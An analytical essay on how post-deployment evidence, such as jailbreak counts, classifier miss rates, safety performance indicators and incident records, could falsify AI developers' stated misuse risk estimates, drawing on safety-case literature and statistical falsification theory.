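# Post-deployment signals that could falsify a developer's misuse likelihood estimates

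## What developers say about the likelihood of misuse

Companies that build large AI models publish estimates, in words or numbers, of how likely people are to use those models to cause serious harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers use these misuse likelihood estimates to justify release, arguing that the model has dangerous uses but that the chance of anyone putting it to them is small enough to accept. Each estimate is a forecast of what strangers will do over months or years. It can be wrong without anybody noticing, because the harm is rare and the people who plan it conceal what they are doing.

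### How a safety case reaches its conclusion

A developer's estimate of misuse likelihood rests on an argument. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation write such arguments down as safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them for the most capable general-purpose models and divides a safety case into four parts. The objective sets how safe is safe enough. The scope defines the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the model and which protections are running. Arguments then link the objective to the evidence, which may be test results or expert reviews. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing case.

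*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) links a broad claim to test results in several steps, using cyberattacks as its example. The top claim, that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too vague to test, so the paper breaks it into claims about particular attackers, methods and targets (decomposition). It then replaces each claim about the real world with a claim about an exercise (substitution). For example, "the model is poor at finding security flaws" becomes "the model failed this set of flaw-finding tasks". Decomposition assumes that the list of attacks is complete, and substitution assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks. The paper includes these assumptions in its diagram as separate claims, and it uses the word "defeater" for a reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. When a safety case turns out to be wrong after release,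 one of these assumptions may be at fault, even if the test scores were accurate.

In older industries, a safety case stays open to revision from the system's design to its decommissioning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. Unless someone reopens the safety case after release, nobody compares its estimate of the likelihood of misuse with what happened.

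### From inability to safeguards

In the simplest safety case, an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not give an attacker significant help even with every protection switched off. Developers mostly relied on this argument when Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024. To check it, a developer has to measure uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's chance of causing harm. Nobody can measure uplift directly, so researchers measure proxies for it.

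Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, and a second group had one of Anthropic's Claude models with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70 times. These ratios compare scores for written plans, all of which contained critical failures, so they do not measure how much more likely an attack becomes.

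Opus 4 stayed below 2.8 times, the level at which Anthropic had said stronger protections become necessary, but the company applied them anyway. Anthropic later explained that, because scores were rising, it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons. The claim that models are unable to give this help has become even harder to defend with later models. On one of the virology tasks in the February report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 against a threshold of 0.8. Anthropic did not repeat the two-day trial for Opus 4.6 because it reserves that expensive test for models below the frontier, for which it still has to choose protections.

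Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to help with serious harm, it has to argue from its safeguards, the measures that keep users from obtaining harmful help. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs) and ban accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly any request. According to Anthropic, users can find universal jailbreaks that defeat refusal training in most current models with an ordinary internet search, so the company also uses classifiers.

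A developer can measure most of a model's ability before release. But a safety case that relies on safeguards also depends on people outside the company who are looking for ways around them, and on how fast staff close the holes those people find. Both can change in the week after the developer signs off on the safety case.

### The February 2026 ratings

Two of the four dangers that Anthropic rates in the February report involve deliberate misuse. The more familiar is non-novel chemical and biological weapons, where individuals or small groups with modest resources produce an agent that already exists. Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from these weapons as "very low but not negligible" and has since corrected the rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

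The February rating rested on two arguments. Anthropic still argued that its weaker models lacked the necessary capability. For the stronger ones, it relied on a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). This second argument assumes that making a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks, so a jailbreak that works only for an afternoon, or that makes the model's answers worse, would be of little use. Anthropic concedes that it has no confident view on whether someone could get a full plan in a single session and carry it out alone. If someone could, it says, the safeguards would still help, but less.

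Anthropic rated novel weapons, which would be engineered to do more damage than any so far, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The attackers in this category are better equipped, such as teams that include experts. Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to cover all the relevant uses, partly because blocking them could hold back useful biology, so this rating again relied on the model's inability to give enough help. The evidence for that was mixed. PhD-level experts who tried to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus made 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic considered 1.8 or more enough to rule out the concern. But the model also passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks, and Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most.

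Anthropic applies each of its ratings to both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the level the world would face if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. In February the company gave both the same rating, but the two risks can differ. If an attacker gets crucial help from Claude that several rival models would have given just as readily, Claude's marginal contribution is close to zero, but the case is clear evidence against a low absolute rating. An attack that relies on another company's unprotected model is evidence against neither rating. Marginal risk can also change while Anthropic does nothing, because it falls when competitors release poorly protected models and rises when they improve their protections. Anyone checking a developer's rating against evidence therefore has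 to know which of the two risks they are testing.

METR (2026), an outside group that evaluates AI models, has disputed one of the February ratings, though not one about misuse. It examined the "very low" rating for the danger that models automate research and development, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it, and criticised the rigour of the analysis. These criticisms concern the argument for the rating and don't settle whether the rating is true. Even a well argued rating may be false, and to find that out, somebody has to look at what happens after release.

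### Words where a number could stand

None of the four February ratings comes with a probability. Yet on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic (2026) says that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The closest thing to a quantity in the misuse chapters is an earlier expectation, which Anthropic repeats, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". One could in principle check this figure by counting the days, but it only describes how often one safeguard will have a known hole, not how often attackers will use it.

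Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are required, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, so what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to match its practices to Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework.

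The thresholds grade capability. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating describes what an attacker could do with an unprotected Astra, but not how many attackers will try or how many will get past the protections. Later that month, OpenAI explicitly discussed safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, but it described them as an "aspirational north star" and focused on training models, where the main concern is what the model itself might do.

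Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has also written safety cases into its safety framework. This commits the company to a form of argument that may or may not conclude with a probability of misuse. Anthropic's ratings and OpenAI's release criterion do not include one.

Developers could conceivably express the likelihood of misuse as a number. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The figure is only an illustration, and according to them no developer has adopted it. Goemans and colleagues considered a numerical limit for their own template but decided against it, because nobody can yet reliably connect test results to such a limit and a figure would suggest a precision that does not exist. That reason is fair, but verbal ratings are imprecise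 too. One reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, so a developer whose private estimate rose from one in a million to one in a thousand could keep using the same words.

### Four claims in one sentence

Besides being vague, a claim about misuse risk can rest on any of several quite different beliefs. A developer can say that "the risk that someone uses our model to make a known biological weapon is very low" without saying which of these beliefs it holds.

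A developer may believe that very few people will try to misuse its model. Anthropic points out that terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties, but it does not say how many attempts it expects.

Or a developer may believe that most people who try will fail, whatever software they use, because laboratory work requires skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily get from text. Specialists call this tacit knowledge and disagree about how much it matters. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments relying on it may create a false sense of security. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

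A third possible ground is that the model adds little to attackers' chances of success, either because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because its safeguards hold. This could be true even if attackers are numerous and sometimes competent. The model's contribution depends on what attackers would have done without it, as Anthropic acknowledges when it discusses how much of the damage could fairly be attributed to AI. An uplift model is a formula with separate terms for attempts, success chances and safeguard strength, while the verbal ratings merge these quantities.

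It is also easy to mistake a developer's confidence in its estimate for the estimate itself. Suppose a company is 90% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. Its overall probability is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure it favours, and nearly all of it comes from the scenario it considers unlikely. If the company reports "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", a reader cannot tell whether "low" describes the favoured figure or the overall one.

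Any one of these beliefs could prove false while the others hold. A surge of attempts would refute the belief that few people will try to misuse a model, while a new universal jailbreak would refute the belief that its safeguards are strong. Proof that amateurs can manage the laboratory work would refute the belief that they lack the necessary tacit knowledge, even if no attacker had ever used the model. So before asking whether a rating such as "very low but not negligible" is right, one has to ask what evidence after release would lead the developer to withdraw it.

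## When observations can refute a stated probability

Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is logically consistent with the event happening or not happening. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at one in a million and one happens, the developer can answer that it was always possible. A critic who put the chance at one in ten can likewise explain a quiet year by answering that nine years in ten would have been quiet anyway. A longer record does not remove the difficulty. A fair coin has a minute but nonzero chance of landing heads a thousand times in a row, so such a run does not contradict the claim that the coin is fair in the way that one black swan contradicts the claim that all swans are white.

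The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific claims must be open to refutation by observation. Probabilities were an awkward case for him, because physics relies on them and physicists do discard the ones that fail. He concluded that scientists adopt a rule of treating sufficiently improbable events as ruled out. Popper was reluctant to set a particular threshold, and according to *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin, 2022), philosophers and statisticians have still not agreed on how improbable is sufficient.

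### Improbable results

The rule is easiest to apply when there is plenty of data. Suppose a developer says that its classifier misses at most 1 harmful request in 1,000. Testers send it 5,000 harmful requests and count 14 misses. If the claim were true, they would expect at most 5. If the miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 0.0007, and it is smaller for any lower rate. Someone who neglects chances below 1 in 1,000 should therefore treat the claim as refuted.

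The words "or more" matter because, as Mayo (2018) points out in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, almost any outcome is very improbable if described in enough detail, so a low probability alone refutes nothing. Suppose the testers had counted 5 misses, just as expected, and had then listed which 5 requests got through. The chance of getting exactly that list is about 7 in a billion billion, yet nobody would treat it as evidence against the classifier. The usual remedy is to specify the event before looking. If an improbable event specified in advance then happens, it counts as evidence against the probabilities that made it improbable, which Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, calls Cournot's principle.

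The tester must still choose which event would count as refuting the claim. The statistician Ronald Fisher and the philosopher Donald Gillies, who wanted to link probability to experience through Popper's idea of refutation, proposed choosing some standard event that is very improbable if the claim is true. The statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that there are many such events and that they can lead to conflicting conclusions. If the developer had claimed a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no misses in 5,000 requests would be about 0.007, so a tester who had chosen that event could "refute" the claim with a perfect result.

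Neyman and Egon Pearson therefore also required that the event be as probable as possible if the claim is false. For the classifier, that event is a high count of misses. If the testers decide beforehand to reject the claim at 12 or more misses, they will wrongly reject a true rate of 1 in 1,000 about once in 200 tests. They will reject the claim about 80% of the time if the true rate is 3 in 1,000, but only about 30% of the time if it is 2 in 1,000, so a classifier that misses twice as often as its developer says would usually pass. Gillies objects that this approach restricts the alternatives artificially. This matters little for a simple count, since a high count is the best sign of any higher miss rate, but Genin notes that in most problems no single event is best against every alternative.

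Popper also wanted the deviation to be reproducible. A freak result may occur once, but if testers can repeat it, he says, "we must assume that the probability estimate is falsified". The testers should therefore draw another 5,000 requests and see whether the excess of misses returns.

### Comparison with a rival

One can also test a claim by asking whether a rival claim makes the data more probable, rather than how improbable the data are if the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one claim divided by their probability under the other. Here the rival claim is a miss rate of 14 in 5,000, the rate the testers observed. Each miss is 2.8 times as probable under the rival as under the developer's figure, so the 14 misses together are about 1.8 million times as probable. Each blocked request is slightly less probable under the rival, which reduces the ratio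 by a factor of about 8,000 over 4,986 blocked requests. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 225 in favour of the rival.

This comparison is biased towards the rival rate because the testers chose it to fit the data, and testers who see the data first can always find a rate that fits at least as well as the developer's. If they had named a rate of 3 in 1,000 in advance, the ratio would still have been nearly 220, so the choice hardly matters in this case. But it can matter a great deal. If they had named 1 in 100, the same 14 misses would have favoured the developer's figure by almost 400,000 to 1, even though that figure fits them badly.

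A likelihood ratio therefore ranks two claims without showing that either is true or false. Mayo concludes that someone who reports only these comparisons has not refuted anything. To refute a claim, they have to add a rule, such as rejecting any claim whose probability given the data falls below a stated level, and then show that the rule does not often lead to wrong conclusions.

Shafer puts both kinds of test on one scale by treating them as bets. A sceptic starts with one dollar, never adds more, and bets against the developer at odds that would be fair if the miss rate were 1 in 1,000. Betting the dollar on "12 or more misses" turns it into about 180 dollars. Buying a bet that pays the likelihood ratio for 3 in 1,000 instead turns it into nearly 220. The more money the sceptic ends up with, the more the result discredits the developer's figure, because such gains would be rare if that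 figure were correct. The sceptic may also stake the winnings on a second test, which helps with false alarms from repeated checking, but may not make several separate bets and report only the ones that paid.

### Degrees of belief and their scores

Testers can measure a miss rate because it is a frequency, but the probability that somebody will use a particular model for an attack next year doesn't look like a frequency, since that year will happen only once. Subjectivists hold that all probabilities are degrees of belief, so on their view observations cannot refute such an estimate. If a developer was 99.9% sure that there would be no attack and then sees one, it should change its mind, but it said nothing false about the world, because it had only reported how sure it was.

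*Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) defends the subjectivist view of probability in physics but argues that the view makes little difference in practice. On this view, the half-life of carbon-14 is a matter of belief, but measurements constrain that belief very tightly. The paper quotes the physicist David Deutsch's rule that if observed frequencies differ significantly from the stated probabilities, according to a test fixed beforehand, "a scientific problem should be deemed to exist". A subjectivist can accept this as a rule about when beliefs must be revised, and will then behave just like someone who thinks probabilities are facts about the world.

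This reply depends on the subjectivist's willingness to revise. A developer could move from one in a million to one in a thousand after an incident and maintain that both figures were reasonable when it gave them. But we can still ask whether it forecasts well. Shafer's betting test checks only whether forecasts were good relative to the tester's knowledge and skill, so nobody has to decide whether a probability is objective or subjective. Suppose a developer gives each month a 2% chance that outsiders will publish a universal jailbreak for its model, and a critic gives each month 20%. If this happens in 3 months out of 12, the critic's forecasts made that record about 160 times more probable than the developer's did. Even if the developer sincerely believed its 2% figure, it would have lost a lot of money by offering bets at those odds.

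With many forecasts, one can also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in twenty, so listeners have reason to put 95% confidence in the next one. The same check applies to a developer's forecasts. If a developer has made 200 independent forecasts at 1% each, about 2 of the events should have happened. If 8 did, the chance of a result at least that bad would be about 0.001 if the forecasts were right, so they fail in the same way as the classifier claim.

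Scoring rules grade each forecast and average the grades. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose certain events happen a tenth of the time. A forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.090, and one who always says 1% averages 0.098. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so playing down a risk makes their expected score worse.

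Neither method works on a single forecast. Forecasters score badly when something they thought improbable happens, but this will occasionally happen to good forecasters too. Developers issue only a handful of ratings a year, and successive ratings of the same danger are not independent because they largely concern the same potential attackers. To build a track record, a developer would have to forecast things that happen often, such as how many jailbreaks outsiders will report in a given quarter. Even a good record on those would be weak evidence about its forecasts of catastrophes, which may depend on quite different judgements.

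### Why "very low" survives

All of these methods require a numerical claim. The testers could calculate how probable 14 misses in 5,000 were because the developer had claimed a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. They could not have done so if the developer had only called the miss rate "very low". The developer could then have said that the observed rate of 0.28% was very low, or said the same of 1% if there had been 50 misses. A developer that can choose what its claim means after seeing the data can always choose the rate that fits them best, and no rival rate can then have a likelihood ratio above 1 against it.

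Genin distinguishes whether data have refuted a claim from whether they could. Under his weaker definitions, a statistical claim is falsifiable if, for any tolerated error rate, there is a test that wrongly rejects the claim no more often than that rate and whose chance of rejecting the claim, if it is false, approaches certainty as the sample grows. "At most 1 in 1,000" meets this standard, but "very low" does not, however large the sample, because nobody has specified which rates would make it false.

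The developer can fix this by stating a range, without knowing the exact rate. If "very low" means anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, testers who suspect that the developer is too optimistic can use the upper end, the rate at which a high count is most likely. They would get the same 0.0007 as before. If the range went up to 1 in 100, they should expect as many as 50 misses, so 14 would not count against the claim. The upper end therefore determines how easily observations could refute the claim. Anthropic's expectation about how often universal jailbreaks will be publicly known has an upper end of one day in five, or 73 days a year, so a year with 200 such days would contradict it.

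A developer can also set an upper limit on the probability of misuse for a whole system. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all with the claim that the probability of misuse causing more than a stated amount of harm is at most Z%. They suggest that a developer might hold the second claim with more confidence because it is weaker. Unlike a claim that the risk is acceptable, it also sets a limit that evidence can count against. Choosing a value for Z determines what evidence would be needed to test the claim, but enough evidence may never arrive, because the harm may be so rare that years without an incident prove little.

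### Blaming the measurement

If the developer has given its number and the testers have found 14 misses, the developer can still reply that the test was at fault. The people who labelled the requests may have marked some harmless ones as harmful, in which case the classifier would have been right to let those through. Only 9 such mistakes would bring the count down to 5. That is a labelling error of less than 0.2%, which is plausible for any team that has to read 5,000 requests.

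The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction doesn't show which claim behind it is false, because no prediction follows from a single claim. The prediction of at most 5 misses follows from the claimed miss rate together with assumptions, such as that the labels are correct, that the requests resemble those of real attackers, that the testers used the same version of the classifier as the public, and that the misses are independent. If the prediction fails, at least one of these claims, including the miss rate itself, is false.

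A longer argument gives a developer more components to blame when its estimate turns out wrong. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a cyber safety case. The fragment had seven components that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a judgement about how attackers will behave.

One response is to give every assumption a probability and update them all on the data. Mayo objects that people can adjust the starting probabilities until the data count against whichever assumption they want to blame. This is easy to do with the classifier. Suppose the true miss rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 14 in 5,000, and that bad labelling, if there was any, would add about 9 false misses. After seeing the 14 misses, a reader who started out 90% sure of the developer's claim and 95% sure of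 the labels should be only about 34% sure of the claim. A reader who was just as sure of the claim but only 70% sure of the labels should still be 79% sure of it.

Mayo thinks scientists can often do better than this by testing the assumptions separately. Biologists once held that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. The agent behind kuru, a fatal brain disease in New Guinea, seemed to have none, and its discoverer first suspected a laboratory mistake. But the agent survived boiling, ultraviolet light and disinfectants, at least one of which should have destroyed it if it had contained nucleic acid. Substances that destroy proteins did disable it. After these tests, it was no longer reasonable to attribute the result to a laboratory mistake.

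The testers can likewise check the labels by asking a second team to grade the 14 misses without knowing what is at stake. That team should also regrade a sample of the 4,986 requests that counted as blocked. If 0.2% of those got through, there were about 10 unrecorded misses. A developer that rechecks only the recorded misses will find only errors that overstated the miss rate. A committee that investigated Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who had invented data, stated the principle that an investigation must give facts that might refute a hypothesis at least as good a chance of emerging as facts that support it.

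Some assumptions will remain that nobody can test on their own. For these, the developer can write down before the test which claim it will give up if the prediction fails. For example, it might commit to withdrawing its claimed miss rate if a second team confirms 12 or more misses, without appealing to unrepresentative requests. This commitment does not make the other assumptions true. If the requests really were unrepresentative, the developer may withdraw a correct claim, and it accepts that risk in advance. Philosophers disagree about how much such commitments add to a test. Rubin (2025) argues that registering a hypothesis and its analysis in advance can help others judge how severe a test was on Mayo's account of severity, but not on Popper's. A developer judging its own product has a more practical reason to commit in advance, because it would otherwise choose what to blame after learning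 which choice lets it keep selling.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires manufacturers to monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. The quantity supports the claim until it crosses the threshold, at which point the claim counts as falsified and the manufacturer has to revise its argument.

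All the parts are necessary. Whether a camera can acceptably miss 1% of pedestrians depends on how the other sensors make up for it, so the miss rate needs a threshold that comes from the safety case. How smoothly a car corners is worth measuring for the passengers' sake, but if no safety claim depends on it, it is an ordinary performance indicator, however precise the target.

The threshold also has to allow for chance. Koopman and Kane give the example of a manufacturer that budgets for one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. One car having such an incident need not falsify anything, because it may be the one in the budget, so the manufacturer has to look at the history of the whole fleet. If the fleet has driven 100 million kilometres and the true rate matches the budget, the chance of at least one incident is 63%, but the chance of four or more is only about 2%. Whoever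 sets the SPI's threshold therefore still has to apply one of the rules for improbable results.

An SPI can show that a claim is false but not that it is true. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a claim may fail while its indicator stays within bounds, and that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. They propose further monitors to watch for this, including one that reports any serious loss that occurs without a lower-level indicator crossing its threshold. A violation low in the argument also does not immediately refute the top claim, because other protections may still hold. In the classifier example, 14 misses refute the claimed miss rate but do not yet refute a claim that the risk of misuse is low, which might also rest on there being few attackers.

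UL 4600 distinguishes lagging metrics, which record harm that has already happened, from leading metrics, which are meant to warn of it. Collisions are a lagging metric, and pedestrians missed by a single sensor are a leading one. Lagging metrics bear directly on whether the system is safe, but the standard does not accept a safety case that relies on them alone. A panel that investigated BP's refineries similarly concluded that relying on after-the-fact measures had impaired the company's ability to detect worsening conditions. Hopkins (2009) agrees that BP relied on measures such as injuries that kept people off work, but denies that the lag was the problem. Many of those injuries come from slips and falls, which have little connection with whether a refinery will explode, and a leading metric can be just as irrelevant to the claim it is supposed to test.

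For this reason the standard strongly recommends that manufacturers compare predictions from their leading metrics with later data from their lagging metrics, and recalibrate the leading ones. A large fleet of cars has enough minor collisions to make this comparison possible. A developer predicting catastrophic misuse has very few events, perhaps none, to check its predictions against.

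## Why counts of serious harm test the estimate poorly

Counting real attacks is the most direct way to test a claim about catastrophic misuse, because it doesn't require assuming that an exercise resembles a real attack. But serious attacks are so rare that the test would take far too long. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of somebody using its model for a mass-casualty attack is at most 0.1% a year. How many years without an attack would support that figure, and how much would one attack count against it?

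### What quiet years rule out

If attacks happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After T years without an attack, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/T, since any higher rate would have produced at least one attack with more than 95% probability. After four years without an attack, the limit is 0.75 attacks a year, which is 750 times the developer's estimate of 0.1% a year. Lowering the limit to that estimate would take 3,000 years without an attack.

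This calculation assumes that every attack enters the count. Nobody would overlook an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, but investigators might never establish that a person had started it, or that this person had used a model. Let d be the probability that somebody recognises and records an attack. Recorded attacks then occur at a rate of dr, and the upper limit on r becomes 3/(dT). If d is one half, the developer needs 6,000 years without a recorded attack. It cannot learn d from those years, because the record would be the same whether no attacks happened or all of them went unrecognised. A developer that knows only that d is at least 0.1 should use 0.1, which means 30,000 years.

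Engineers shorten such waits by running many copies of a system at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is more than 1.1 million years with one computer on test, and still 114 years with 10,000. The problem is milder for self-driving cars, but Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

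Running many copies of an AI model does not lengthen the developer's record, because the claim covers everything that all users do in a year. If ten developers made the same claim and their records were independent, they could pool those records and wait 300 years instead of 3,000. But the records are not independent, because the same attackers can choose among all ten models. The developers would also have to keep their models and safeguards roughly the same for those 300 years, and in practice they replace them within months.

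An attack would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. If the developer's claim is true, the chance of an attack in the first year is at most 0.1%. If the true rate is 1%, the first year will still pass without an attack 99% of the time. An attack is ten times as probable at 1% as at 0.1%, but a quiet year favours the lower rate by only about 1.009 to 1, so it would take about 250 quiet years to cancel the evidence of one attack. Imperfect detection widens this difference, because missed attacks weaken the evidence from quiet years, while a recorded attack is still ten times as probable at the higher rate whatever the value of d, as long as d is the same at both rates.

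### Comparing the experts' estimates

The figures in this example are close to specialists' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong tournament records. The median expert gave a 0.3% probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to assume that AI matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

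Suppose one estimate puts the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without one is 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012, times as probable on the lower estimate. These factors multiply, so it would take about 247 such years to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of 0.3%. Even if the lower estimate is right, the chance of 247 years without an epidemic is slightly less than half. An epidemic in any one year would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, and two would favour it by 25 to 1, but waiting for epidemics is not an acceptable way to test the estimates.

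The experts also estimated how much protections would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The median estimate fell by about two thirds, to 0.4%, if developers also kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and if sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA had to screen their customers and orders. Someone testing this by counting epidemics would need about 350 years without one for the evidence to favour 0.4% over 1.25% by 20 to 1.

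Experts disagree by much more than these medians suggest. Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3%. A quarter of them said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more. The higher figure is 200 times the lower one, but it would still take about 300 years without an event to favour the lower one by 20 to 1. The wait is roughly 3 divided by the difference between the two rates, so making the lower rate even smaller would barely shorten it.

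Claims about marginal risk are even harder to test. The surveys asked about all epidemics that people cause, and Parry and colleagues explicitly included laboratory accidents. Suppose a developer's model raises the yearly risk of such an epidemic from 0.3% to 0.4%. It would take about 3,000 years without an epidemic to favour 0.3% over 0.4% by 20 to 1, the same as for a claim of 0.1% with no other source of risk. In this case, though, an epidemic would also be weak evidence, because it is only a third more probable at 0.4% than at 0.3%. It would be strong evidence only if investigators could show that the model had contributed.

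Most of the experts also expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That result refutes the experts' forecast of when the danger would increase, but it cannot show whether 1.5% was the right estimate of the increased risk.

### How much must come from other evidence

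Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because regulators demanded fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from civil aircraft equipment. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how little a period without failure can establish. If a system has run for time t₀ without failure, an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure at t₀/(t + t₀), so three years without failure would give only a 50% chance of three more.

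Someone with a prior opinion can expect a longer quiet period, but mostly because of that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini represent prior belief with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act roughly like a past record of *a* failures in *b* years. Suppose a developer starts with one failure in 1,000 years, an average estimate of 0.1% a year, and a critic starts with one in 100 years. After three quiet years, the developer's estimate is 0.0997% and the critic's is 0.97%, so they disagree almost as much as before. Someone who started with one failure in 333 years, an average estimate of 0.3%, would need about 167 quiet years to reach 0.2%. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues made that change after hearing about an eight-week laboratory trial in which language models had not helped novices.

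How much an attack would change the developer's estimate also depends on its prior belief. An attack in the first year would double the estimate of the developer that started with one failure in 1,000 years. If it had started with ten failures in 10,000 years, which is the same average held with far more confidence, its estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.11%. A sufficiently confident developer can therefore keep its rating after a catastrophe, so it is important to ask what that confidence is based on.

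The developer's record with earlier models is one possible source of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has worked n times out of n. For an observer who began with no opinion of the method, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for AI, since developers release new models because they are more capable. It is also unclear whether the earlier releases were successes. Ten models that each carried a 1% risk of catastrophe would probably have caused none, but all ten would have missed a target of 0.1%.

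Stating a complete prior belief is risky because it requires assumptions that nobody can justify, and the result depends heavily on them when there are few or no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then finds the prior belief that fits this statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

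Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the risk of an attack is at most 0.01% a year, and wants to show that it is at most 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at 0.01% and the other 10% just above 0.1%, because, of the rates that would make the claim false, those make years without an attack most likely. Three such years raise the assessor's confidence in the claim from 90% to 90.02%. Reaching 95% would take about 830 years. That is much less than the 3,000 needed without any initial confidence, but the assessor had to start with most of the confidence. According to Zhao and colleagues, assessors should base this initial confidence on how many similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be as safe as expected. A developer of frontier models has few similar systems to compare, and none with a long enough record.

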